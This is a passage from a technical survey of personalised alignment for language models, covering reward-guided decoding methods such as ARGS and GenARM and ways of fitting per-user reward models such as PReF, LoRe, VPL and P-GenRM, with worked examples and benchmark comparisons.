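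Here p is the base model's probability for the token, and λ is the weight on the reward. At each step the decoder takes the k most probable tokens, appends each to the text so far, obtains a reward for each extended text and keeps the token with the highest score. Setting λ to 0 gives greedy decoding.

Suppose the base model gives a casual opening a probability of 0.6 and a formal one 0.3. Their natural logarithms are −0.51 and −1.20. One user prefers formal replies and another casual ones. Each user's personal reward model gives 1 to the style that user prefers and 0 to the other. A shared reward model fitted to an evenly split population gives 0.5 to both. With λ = 1, the scores are as follows.

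| User and reward | Casual opening | Formal opening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal user, personal reward | −0.51 + 0 = −0.51 | −1.20 + 1 = −0.20 | formal |
| Casual user, personal reward | −0.51 + 1 = 0.49 | −1.20 + 0 = −1.20 | casual |
| Either user, shared reward | −0.51 + 0.5 = −0.01 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 | casual |

With personal rewards, the same base model produces the opening each user prefers. The shared reward adds the same amount to both options, so the base model still produces its default opening, which matches the casual user's preference only by chance.

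For the formal user, the reward has to overcome a gap of ln(0.6) − ln(0.3) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the formal opening wins only if λ is above 0.69. A shared reward can also overcome the gap if enough people prefer the formal style. With λ = 1, a Bradley-Terry reward does so when more than two thirds of people prefer it, assuming the openings earn the same rewards as the complete answers. The casual user then gets a formal reply as well.

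The decoder can also sample from the scores instead of taking the highest, which weakens the reward's effect. With λ = 1 and only these two options, the formal user would get the formal opening 58% of the time, up from 33% without the reward. Khanov and colleagues found that sampling gave more varied text but lower average rewards than always taking the highest score.

ARGS differs from RAIN in which properties of the reward matter. Adding a constant to r_u raises all the candidates' scores equally and doesn't affect the choice between them, so ARGS needs no baseline. But doubling r_u has the same effect as doubling λ, so two users with equally firm tastes could get different amounts of steering if one user's reward model produces a wider spread of scores.

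Khanov and colleagues tested the method on the HH dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already fine-tuned on good responses. With k = 10 and a weight of 1.5, the average reward rose by about 20% over greedy decoding. The same reward model both guided and scored the text, so the rise mainly confirms that the steering worked as designed. In a more independent check, GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer as good as or better than the greedy one on 64% of 300 prompts.

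ARGS did worse in later comparisons. In Hung and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won 20.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.3% for ordinary decoding. On MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn conversations out of ten, ARGS scored 3.2 and ordinary decoding scored 8.1. With a Mistral model, ARGS was close to ordinary decoding on both benchmarks, so the drop in performance depended on the model or on how well the settings suited it.

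### Why a reward model can misjudge fragments

ARGS computes a reward after every token, but its reward model was trained on complete answers. Bradley-Terry training compares the scores of two finished texts and does not directly constrain the scores of unfinished ones. Two reward models could therefore give the same score to every complete answer but different scores to every fragment.

A fragment's value also depends on what comes next. An answer that opens with a common myth may go on to refute it or repeat it. Someone who likes concise answers may welcome a short first sentence, but that sentence reveals little about whether the answer will run to two paragraphs or ten. Tone is easier to judge early, because opening with "Hey" is strong evidence that a reply will be casual. Token-level rewards should therefore work better for tone than for length, structure or depth.

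Reward models may also penalise unfinished text. If a model has learned that good answers end properly, it could favour any token that closes a sentence. This could explain why answers were shorter when Hung and colleagues overwrote weak drafts in their experiment, although they did not test this.

They varied how much text DARWIN writes between comparisons. With one cycle, the win rate was 28.4% when they compared drafts every 20 tokens, 31.0% at 80 tokens and 29.4% at 100. They attribute the rise to more stable rewards on longer passages. But performance did not improve when the draft ran further ahead before being scored, which complicates this explanation. Longer intervals also give the drafts more time to diverge, which may explain part of the gain.

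An obvious remedy is to finish the answer before judging the token. The base model would write a full continuation for each of ten candidate tokens, and the reward model would score each result. This uses the reward model on the kind of text it was trained on, but it takes far more computation. Transfer-Q shortens the process by writing only 20 more tokens per candidate, yet in a comparison in *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), it still took 130.5 seconds to produce 128 tokens, while ARGS took 7.7 seconds. Transfer-Q's shortened continuations are also still fragments.

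### GenARM: learning a reward for each token

Xu and colleagues changed the reward model itself. GenARM's reward model is a second language model, which gives a probability q to each possible next token. The reward for a complete answer is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

r(x, y) = log q(y1 | x) + log q(y2 | x, y1) + … + log q(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1)

The symbols y1 to yT are the answer's tokens in order. Training uses the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers as an ordinary reward model. It minimises the average of

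−ln sigmoid(a · [r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)])

where a is a constant, set to 0.05 in the main experiment. This is the Bradley-Terry loss from before with a different kind of reward inside it. Nobody has to label individual tokens.

The change helps with fragments because a fragment's probability must equal the total probability of all the answers that begin with it. Suppose q describes the formal user and allows only three answers. Two begin with "Dear" and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and one begins with "Hey" and has a probability of 0.3. The opening "Dear" must then have a probability of 0.7. An opening's score thus depends on the answers it can lead to, whereas an ordinary reward model can give an opening any score. With limited data, the learned probabilities will only approximate this ideal.

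Xu and colleagues prove that a reward model restricted to log-probabilities can represent any preferences that an unrestricted one can. Any reward function becomes a log-probability if, for each prompt, we subtract the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all possible answers. If a prompt had only two possible answers, with rewards of 2 and 1, the new values would be −0.31 and −1.31. The gap is still 1, and Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on gaps. The proof does not show how well the model will learn these preferences from a finite set of choices.

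During decoding, GenARM multiplies two probabilities for each token:

new probability ∝ p(token) · q(token)^λ

Taking logarithms gives log p + λ · log q, which has the same form as the ARGS score. Xu and colleagues write 1/β for λ. In the earlier example, p is 0.6 for "Hey" and 0.3 for "Dear". If q is 0.3 for "Hey" and 0.7 for "Dear", the products at λ = 1 are 0.18 and 0.21. The formal user then gets "Dear" 54% of the time at λ = 1 and 73% at λ = 2. One pass through the reward model gives q for the whole vocabulary, so there is no need to score ten extended texts one by one.

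This rule is still an approximation, because the theory behind it reweights complete answers, while the decoder rescales the probabilities at every step. A token can score well under both models and still lead somewhere the base model has no good continuation, and the rule doesn't account for that.

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues used the same HH data and 7-billion-parameter base model as Khanov and colleagues. They limited answers to 128 tokens and had GPT-4 compare responses to 300 prompts.

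| GenARM against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65% | 8% | 26% |
| Transfer-Q | 66% | 6% | 28% |
| CARDS (scores short segments) | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| DPO (retraining) | 48% | 7% | 45% |

The result against ARGS is good evidence for training the reward at token level, since both methods steered the same base model with rewards fitted to the same kind of data. ARGS lost 71% of its comparisons with DPO. Xu and colleagues also report that ARGS often produced gibberish as its answers grew longer, as one would expect if misjudged fragments affect later steps.

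GenARM can steer a base model much larger than its reward model. In a second experiment, a 7-billion-weight reward model guided Tulu2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. At every size, GenARM beat choosing the best of 16 complete answers. With the largest model, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO achieves by retraining all 70 billion weights. For personalisation, this ability to steer larger models matters more than the narrow win over DPO, because an operator could adapt a small reward model to each user without retraining the base model.

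All of these rewards were shared across users. GenARM can combine several reward models with adjustable weights, and PAD does this differently, using named attributes, but weighting helpfulness against harmlessness falls far short of fitting one person's voice. Rezk and colleagues tested personal rewards in this kind of decoding, and their results were much less encouraging.

### Choosing the strength of the reward

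If λ is too low, the reward has no visible effect. In the two-user example, any value under 0.69 leaves the formal user with a casual greeting, however accurate the reward model is. The λ required also varies by position. If the base model gives an ordinary word probability 0.95 and its formal synonym 0.01, λ must exceed ln 95, about 4.6, for the same reward gap of 1 to change the word. A λ that fixes the greeting may therefore leave the rest of the reply unchanged.

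If λ is too high, small errors in the reward can override the base model's probabilities. Suppose the correct formal word has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1, while an unsuitable token has a probability of 0.01 but the formal user's reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1.5. The unsuitable token scores higher once λ passes 6.8. Restricting the choice to the top k tokens helps, but less when the base model gives one token nearly all the probability, because the tenth most probable token may then be nonsense. Errors also accumulate over a reply. If steering picks a bad token 1% of the time and the errors are independent, 72% of 128-token replies will contain at least one.

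Khanov and colleagues observed this trade-off when they raised the weight. The average reward, as scored by the reward model itself, rose to a peak and then fell, and answers became less related to their prompts at high weights. They attribute this to a strong weight favouring tokens with a high immediate reward over the quality of the whole answer. Hung and colleagues add that a fixed weight is badly suited to an unbounded reward, which may outweigh the base model on one prompt and have little effect on another.

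To limit the damage, operators can standardise each user's rewards so that the same λ has a similar effect for everyone, and tune λ on choices held back from training. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) instead transforms the reward before using it, on the view that the best reward for steering may differ from what the user values. This transformation adds about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token response, which is negligible next to the 14 seconds ARGS took per prompt in that study.

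*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem, which it calls oversteering, by penalising changes to the base model's probabilities. The method samples complete answers, scores them, and uses the scores to adjust small vectors added to the model's internal state just before the output layer, then samples again. Because the reward model scores only complete answers, the method avoids the problem with fragments. It achieved the highest rewards in six of seven tests, with diversity and coherence similar to Best-of-N. These are again gains on the reward being optimised, so they are not evidence of user satisfaction if the reward itself is wrong.

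### Computation, memory and access

Token-level guidance calls the reward model far more often than a search that compares longer passages. For a 128-token reply, ARGS with k = 10 needs 1,280 reward scores, and GenARM needs 128 passes through its reward model. One DARWIN cycle with five drafts scores each draft at 40, 80 and 120 tokens, so it needs only 15 scores during writing, but the base model has to write five drafts instead of one.

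| Method | Extra work | Extra model in memory | What the operator needs from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIN | several drafts per position, each judged twice by the base model | none | token probabilities |
| RAIN with r_u (untested) | several drafts per position, each scored once | reward model | token probabilities |
| DARWIN | five drafts per cycle, scored every 40 tokens | reward model | the ability to continue a partial answer |
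| ARGS | k reward scores per token | reward model | probabilities of the top k tokens |
| GenARM | one reward-model pass per token | reward model with the same vocabulary | probabilities of all tokens |

The number of reward scores overstates the difference in waiting time, because a graphics processor can score several candidates at once and reuse its work on the text they share. Khanov and colleagues found that generation took 1.9 times as long as usual with k = 10, using a base model of 2.7 billion weights and a much smaller reward model. Shrinking the reward model from 350 million to 125 million weights made little difference to the results. With two 7-billion-weight models, Xu and colleagues measured 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens with GenARM, 7.7 seconds with ARGS, and 87.1 seconds with CARDS, which repeatedly generates short segments until one is good enough.

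Giving each user a separate 7-billion-weight reward model would cancel the benefit of sharing the base model. Personal rewards are therefore practical at scale only if users share most of the reward model and only a small set of numbers is specific to each user.

Access to the base model may determine which method an operator can use before cost does. ARGS and GenARM need the base model's probabilities at every step, which an operator running an open-weight model can read directly. GenARM also needs both models to divide text into the same tokens, because it multiplies their probabilities one token at a time. ARGS doesn't need this, because its reward model can read the candidate as plain text. The vectors that Entesari and colleagues add require access to the model's internal state. A company that buys answers from a commercial service may have none of this access. It can still use DARWIN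 if the service can continue a partial answer. If the service returns only finished text, the personal reward model can only choose among complete answers.

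## Learning one user's reward model from that user's choices

The personal reward r_u(x, y) has to come from choices the user has already made, and most people make very few.

### A separate model for every user

The direct approach trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on one person's choices alone. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) write in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a reward model usually needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled comparisons. Hardly any user supplies that many. In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. When Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) set aside half of each participant's conversations for testing in *LoRe*, they had an average of fewer than four comparisons per person left for training.

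A separate reward model for each user has too many weights to fit from four comparisons, even if the operator freezes a pretrained model and trains only a new output layer. The reward model that Bose and colleagues used turns each answer into 4,096 numbers, so the new layer has 4,096 weights. Infinitely many settings of those weights would reproduce all four choices, but they would not all predict the same fifth choice.

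As a baseline, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each simulated user. These models did poorly, and needed about 25 times as many answers per user to match a method that shares most of the reward model across users. Separate models may suit professional annotators. In TL;DR, a dataset of human judgements on summaries of Reddit posts, the 40 busiest annotators made about 4,000 comparisons each.

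### Shared components and user weights

The main economy is to split the reward into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to the user:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_1 · φ_1(x, y) + w_2 · φ_2(x, y) + …

Each component φ_k is a function that scores an answer in some respect. Developers learn the components from all users' choices and then freeze them. Only the weights w_u are specific to the user, and there are usually two to a dozen of them.

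Suppose there are two components, brevity and warmth. Answer A is short and curt, and answer B is longer and friendlier. One user has weights of 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and another has the reverse.

| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Reward for the brevity user | Reward for the warmth user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 |

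The two users rank the same answers in opposite orders, although both rewards use the same component scores. For each user, the two answers' rewards differ by 1.2, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that each user will pick their favoured answer 77% of the time. A shared reward with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would score both answers 1.5.

Fitting a new user now means estimating two numbers instead of 4,096. The users' weights also take little storage. At four bytes per weight, six weights for each of a million users take up 24 megabytes, less than a 7-billion-weight reward model for a single user.

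In practice, the components have no names, because training finds whatever patterns best predict the choices. They are also not unique. For example, we could replace brevity and warmth with "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth", so that answer A scores 3 and 3, and answer B scores 3 and −1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the brevity user's rewards would again be 2.4 and 1.2. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe how the answers at the two ends of each learned component differ. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", were close to the traits the researchers had used to create their simulated users.

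Mixed components do no harm as long as they still capture every difference that matters. But if they all measure nearly the same thing, no change of weights can distinguish one user from another. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a related design, where a small network called a router sets the weights from the prompt. Under ordinary training, the router weighted the components almost equally, and the components' scores were strongly correlated. Adding penalties that push the router to use fewer components and the components to differ from each other largely removed the overlap. Adapting the router to new preferences with 50 examples then raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points without the penalties. On a separate dataset of Reddit answers, the penalties lowered overall accuracy by two to three points.

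Factorisation also assumes that every user's taste is a combination of tastes found in the training data. If someone wants sources for every claim and no component tracks sources, no set of weights can represent that preference.

### PReF and LoRe: fitting the components

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, starts from a table of users' choices, with one row per user and one column per pair of answers. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few patterns, gives initial estimates of the components and the user weights. Training then adjusts both to predict the choices, with a penalty on large weights. Removing either the decomposition or the penalty made results vary much more between training runs. Using more than six components helped little.

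Such a table is useful only if different users judge the same pairs, and most datasets lack this overlap. PRISM has none, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate users and add judgements until each prompt had 50.

Their other dataset, Attributes, has 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a taste for concise responses, and 100 recorded preferences. On new users, PReF scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. The paper describes these figures as win rates in one place and as a measure of ranking accuracy in another, but 50% means no benefit either way.

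Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons set each person's weights for the components learned from the simulated users. The volunteers didn't know when this learning phase ended. In the other 15, they chose between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's ordinary one, and preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The interval is wide, but it excludes an even split.

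LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, uses the same formula. Bose and colleagues built its components as a new output layer on a frozen reward model that returns several numbers instead of one. They fit the components and the training users' weights together. For a new user, they fit only the weights. LoRe does not need users to have judged the same pairs. It averages the loss within each user first, which stops the most active users from dominating.

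LoRe requires a user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, whereas PReF lets them take any value. LoRe therefore can't represent a dislike of warmth by giving a warmth component a negative weight, and must use a separate component that rewards cool replies. The constraint also limits how strong a preference can be, because the difference in a user's reward between two answers can't exceed the largest difference in any single component.

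Bose and colleagues obtained their highest accuracy on PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users. In the setting with the most diverse users, LoRe predicted 93.3% of the choices of 1,000 new users from nine comparisons each, while a shared reward predicted 86.4%. But PersonalLLM creates each user as a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, so LoRe's assumption holds there by construction. On the harder test of TL;DR annotators, LoRe reached 66.7% and the shared reward 64.3%, with 150 comparisons from each of 20 annotators to train the components and 50 from each of 20 new annotators.

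### PAL and VPL: positions and latent variables

*PAL* (2024) places answers and each user's ideal point in the same space. The closer an answer is to a user's point, the higher its reward for that user. All users share the map that places answers in the space and a few prototype points. Each user's point is a weighted average of the prototypes, and only the weights differ between users.

A distance-based reward can represent a preference for a middle value. Someone whose ideal length is 150 words would rank an answer of that length above answers of 50 and 400 words. A factorised reward can't do this with a component that simply measures length, because any weight on it favours either the longest answer or the shortest. It would need a component that peaks near 150 words. However, Bose and colleagues show that a second version of PAL, in which the ideal point changes with the prompt, is a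 special case of the factorised reward.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL). An encoder network shared by all users takes one user's past comparisons and produces a latent variable, a list of numbers that represents that user's preferences. A shared reward network then uses this list to score an answer. Training adds noise to the latent variable so that the reward network learns to handle values between those of the training users. A new user requires no further training, because one pass through the encoder produces their list.

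This convenience may limit how much VPL gains from further data. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test on Attributes, VPL scored 78% after five answers, slightly above PReF, but only 80% after ten and twenty. PAL rose from 56% to 61%. Bose and colleagues found that the latent variables in VPL and PAL barely changed as new users supplied more examples. When data is sparse, VPL's latent variable can stop carrying information, so the reward network ignores it and applies the same reward function to every user.

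PAL's problem may be that it transfers poorly to new users. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues measured its accuracy at 70.8% for users whose other choices were in its training data and 59.0% for new users. On the TL;DR annotators, with 50 comparisons from each new user, PAL reached 63.8% and VPL 62.7%, both slightly below the shared reward.

### Meta Reward Modeling: a trained starting point

Four comparisons from a user won't move that user's weights far from where the fitting starts, so the starting weights matter. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which trains these starting weights. All users share the starting weights and the components, and the method adapts the weights to each user in a single step.

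In the brevity and warmth example, suppose the starting weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and a new user picks A over B. The step adds

step size × (1 − P) × (component scores of A − component scores of B)

where P is the probability that the current weights gave to the user's choice. Here P is 0.5 and the difference in component scores is (2, −2). A step size of 0.3 changes the weights by 0.3 and −0.3, to 0.8 and 0.2. One choice has turned the average user into the brevity user. A larger step would have overshot, and a different starting point would have needed a different step.

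For each of many users, training takes the step with a tenth of the user's comparisons, measures the error on the rest, and adjusts the starting weights and the components to reduce that error. Users with large remaining errors count for more, so that the method also serves those whose choices are hard to predict.

Cai and colleagues tested two components on 1,287 PRISM users, half of them new, with an average of six dialogues each. Accuracy on new users was 64.9% with the pretrained model that most baselines used, compared with 64.2% for a shared reward. A newer pretrained model raised the 64.9% to 65.2%, but that improvement doesn't come from personalisation. Replacing the trained starting point with ordinary fitting lowered accuracy to 63.1%, below the shared reward.

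Accuracy for the lowest-scoring tenth of new users was 37.9%, up from 36.1% with ordinary fitting. Small tests can produce scores this low by chance. If the true accuracy were 65% for every user and each user's test had ten pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

### Representing uncertainty about a user

The methods described so far learn one set of weights per user, whether from three choices or three hundred. Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorisation instead represents each user by a normal distribution, whose centre estimates the person's tastes and whose spread shows how uncertain that estimate is.

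A shared encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a distribution. The method combines these distributions by averaging their centres, weighted by 1/variance. Suppose one comparison puts the user at 1.0 on some dimension with a variance of 1, and a vaguer one puts them at 0 with a variance of 4. The combined centre is (1.0 × 1 + 0 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.8, and the combined variance is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Each added comparison shrinks the combined variance, even if it contradicts the others, so the encoder can represent inconsistent tastes only by giving individual comparisons a high variance.

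Each shared component has a normal distribution too. A component gets more weight the closer its centre and spread are to the user's. Training then reduces the reward gap between two answers when the components disagree about them:

adjusted gap = m / √(1 + π · s² / 8)

Here m is the user's ordinary reward gap, and s² is the variance of the component gaps around m, using the user's weights. For the brevity user, the component gaps between A and B are 2 and −2, m is 1.2, and s² is 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 3.2² = 2.56. The adjusted gap is 0.85, which lowers the predicted probability of choosing A from 77% to 70%. If a user's weight were all on one component, the gap would not change.

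The adjustment doesn't change the sign of the gap, so it never reverses a prediction. It helps by reducing the influence of ambiguous examples in training and by bringing predicted probabilities closer to actual frequencies. On PRISM, the two differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a shared reward. Better calibration would be useful in the version of RAIN that turns rewards into probabilities.

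Accuracy improved less. Lee and colleagues tested 623 new PRISM users with about ten comparisons each, and reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for the shared reward. With 1,000 new PersonalLLM users and nine comparisons each, they reached 95.1%, compared with 90.5%. The method computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds without any fitting. PReF, LoRe and PAL took between 83 and 114 milliseconds, not counting the time to read the user's comparisons.

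### Updating a few weights from the user's context

An operator could put a user's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt and rely on in-context learning instead of user weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether the predictions of reward models trained this way depend on which answers the user preferred. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples, so that the history showed the opposite preferences. Only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed.

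On one dataset, adding examples to the reward models' prompts raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new prompts was only 53%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models use the examples for shortcuts, such as recognising earlier questions. Instructing the models to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. The models had only 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, so larger ones may use the labels better.

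Their alternative is test-time training, which writes each comparison into the reward model's weights. Everyone shares the same starting model. For each user, the method changes one weight matrix W in every sixth layer:

new W = old W + η · v · (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

k_chosen and k_rejected are lists of numbers from inside the model that represent the two complete answers, η is the step size, and v is a direction associated with high reward. The transpose, ᵀ, makes the product of the two lists a matrix.

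The update raises the reward of new answers that resemble the chosen one and lowers the reward of those that resemble the rejected one. In a simplified single layer, where the component scores from the earlier example stand for k, a user who picks A over B has a difference of (2, −2). A new answer with scores of (2, 1) gains reward in proportion to 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, while a warmer one with scores of (1, 3) loses reward in proportion to 4. Swapping the labels would reverse both effects exactly. In the full models, 78% of predictions changed when the labels were swapped.

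An operator can calculate the update in one pass through the model, without iterative fitting. The examples then no longer have to be in the prompt, which made scoring about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as with in-context learning.

Every user in the study was simulated and supplied four comparisons. On a dataset with two types of user, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 75.4%, compared with 49.9% for a shared reward and 69.6% for Meta Reward Modeling. With four types, the figures, in the same order, were 64.0%, 58.4% and 59.4%. On PersonalLLM, with 100 familiar users and 20 new ones, they were 61.3%, 48.8% and 58.2%. The gain with two types was large partly because one informative comparison could settle which type a user was.

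### P-GenRM: writing a rubric before judging

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, ICLR 2026) expresses the personal part of the reward in words. Given three of the user's past comparisons and a new prompt, the reward model writes a short persona, derives a list of weighted criteria, and scores each answer against them. The criteria change with the topic. When one user asked for music recommendations, helpfulness had a weight of 30, factual accuracy 20 and creativity 10. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, the model dropped creativity and added openness to several viewpoints, with a weight of 15. Fixed user weights can't adapt like this unless the reward components themselves depend on the prompt.

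Training has three stages. The model first imitates rubrics written by OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for picking the answer the user chose and, with half the weight, for covering the preferences the user had stated. The last stage focuses on difficult pairs. An untrained model can also write a persona and a rubric, but with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, accuracy on PRISM was 58.3% from the prompt alone and 65.3% after training.

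The tests used filtered data from 131 users of the voting website Chatbot Arena and 720 PRISM users. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a shared reward trained on the same population. The method's reported 2.3% improvement is an average, in percentage points, across both datasets and two model sizes. It is measured against SynthesizeMe, an earlier method that infers a fixed persona.

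P-GenRM gained another three points from extra scoring. It writes several rubrics for the same user and averages the resulting scores. It also groups users around 50 prototypes, finds the most similar people in the user's group, and adds the average score based on those people's preferences.

| Scorings for each answer | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the user's own history | 72.7% | 65.3% |
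| 16 own | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 own | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 own and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 own and 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Most of the gain comes from repetition. Borrowing from eight similar users scored only 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than using 32 of the user's own scorings, which is well within the margin of error, though it needed fewer scorings. Borrowing from sixteen users eliminated the gain.

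P-GenRM's rubric makes its judgements easy to inspect, but the model has to write a passage of text before it can return a score. It therefore cannot score every token as ARGS does, and is better suited to comparing a few long drafts or finished answers.

### Why the accuracy figures don't form a league table

The table below sets each method beside a shared reward in the same experiment.

| Method | Users in the test | Comparisons from each user | Accuracy | Shared reward |
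|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 643 new PRISM users | 3.9 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| PAL (run by Bose and colleagues) | the same | 3.9 | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL (run by Bose and colleagues) | the same | 3.9 | 58.2% | 61.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | about 640 new PRISM users | half of about 6 dialogues | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| Variational reward factorisation | 623 new PRISM users | 9.6 | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| P-GenRM, one scoring | 720 PRISM users, filtered data | 3 | 65.3% | 63.3% |
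| PReF (run by Lee and colleagues) | 1,000 new simulated users, PersonalLLM | 9 | 81.1% | 90.5% |
| Test-time training | 120 simulated users, PersonalLLM | 4 | 61.3% | 48.8% |

Scores in the last two columns are comparable only within a row. The shared reward scores 90.5% in one PersonalLLM row and 48.8% in the other, so the two studies must have used very different pairs of answers. Lee and colleagues paired the best answer to each prompt for a given user with the worst, and many users agree on which of those two is better.

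The same method can score very differently on the same dataset. LoRe's accuracy on new PRISM users was 71.0% in its own paper, 63.1% in a rerun by Cai and colleagues, and 59.7% in a rerun by Lee and colleagues. The shared reward did slightly better in both reruns. Lee and colleagues also found that VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF all scored below the shared reward on PersonalLLM, averaged across familiar and new users. PReF predicted familiar users' choices with 94.4% accuracy but lost its lead on new users.

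Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the original paper can overstate a method's performance and a later rerun can understate it. Still, two independent groups failed to reproduce LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM. The three newer methods in the table gained only 0.7 to 2.1 points over a shared reward there, using three to ten choices per person. Rezk and colleagues' independent comparison in decoding also shows that higher accuracy does not guarantee better text.

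### Choosing what to ask a new user

Some comparisons reveal much more about a user than others, so a system that can choose its comparisons needs fewer of them. PReF shows the user the pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain given the user's earlier choices. For each past comparison, it records how the two responses differed on every component, and it gives less weight to comparisons whose result it could already predict.

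Suppose a new user has answered three questions. In each, the two answers differed by 2 in brevity and not at all in warmth, and the user was equally likely to choose either. Each question adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1 to the information about brevity. If each component starts at 1, the totals are 4 for brevity and 1 for warmth. The uncertainty about a new pair that differs by 2 in only one component is 2 / √total, which is 1 for brevity and 2 for warmth, so the system should ask about warmth next. PReF can steer the base model to write two answers that differ in the desired way, so it doesn't have to search for a suitable pair.

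In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The method relies on good components, since its questions can't cover a trait that none of the components measures.

UserAlign and T-POP, both from 2025, also choose their questions. UserAlign asks the user to compare answers from a fixed pool and narrows the pool to the one that suits the user best. It asks fewer questions by assuming that every choice is free of error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, a user whose reward gap between two answers is 1 will pick the less preferred one 27% of the time, and one such error could eliminate the best answer. T-POP learns a reward while the user works with the system and uses that reward to steer decoding. It has to balance learning about the user with offering good answers, because the pair that would reveal most about the user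 may not contain the answer the user would like best.

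## Rewards built from named attributes such as tone and expertise

Attribute-based rewards use qualities that people can name, such as formality or expertise, and describe each user by how much of each quality they want. PAD takes this description from the user in words, while Drift infers it from the user's past choices. By contrast, the components of a factorised reward learned from choices have no names, so a user can't tell what a weight of 0.8 refers to, or correct it.

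### One question, two readers

Both methods add attribute scores to the base model's log-probability for each token, which is a form of reward-guided decoding:

score(token) = log p(token) + λ · [w_1 · f_1(token) + w_2 · f_2(token) + …]

Here f_k measures how well the token suits attribute k, and w_k is the user's weight for that attribute. A negative weight steers decoding away from the attribute.

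Suppose a botanist and a beginner both ask why leaves turn red in autumn. The botanist wants a brief, expert answer, and the beginner wants a detailed, simple one. The attributes are expertise and brevity, λ is 1, and the numbers are invented. For simplicity, each candidate word is a single token. Anthocyanins are the red pigments in the leaves.

| Next word | p | log p | Expertise | Brevity | Botanist, weights (1, 1) | Beginner, weights (−1, −1) |
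|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Anthocyanins | 0.1 | −2.30 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | −4.80 |
| Imagine | 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −4.80 | 0.20 |

The botanist's answer opens with "Anthocyanins" and the beginner's with "Imagine", though the base model would have started both with "Leaves". If the botanist asks for more detail, the weight on brevity changes from 1 to −1. The score for "Anthocyanins" then drops to −0.80, and the answer opens with "Leaves". Raising the weight on expertise from 1 to 1.2 would raise that score to −0.40, and the answer would open with "Anthocyanins" again.

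### PAD: from a description to a vector

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD* (Personalized Alignment at Decoding-time), write the reward for adding token a to the text so far, s, as

R(p, s, a) = w_p · φ(s, a)

where p is the user's preference, w_p is a vector derived from it, and φ(s, a) is a vector of features of the text. To judge an unfinished answer, the decoder needs the expected future reward, Q, which has the same form:

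Q(p, s, a) = w_p · ψ(s, a)

Here ψ(s, a), known in reinforcement learning as the successor features, is the expected sum of the features from this token to the end of the answer. The weights w_p can move outside the sum because they do not depend on the text. If "Anthocyanins" is equally likely to lead to answers with feature totals of (8, 2) and (6, 4), then ψ is (7, 3). The same ψ gives an expected reward of 10 for a user with weights (1, 1) and 4 for a user with weights (1, −1), so each user does not need a separate forecast.

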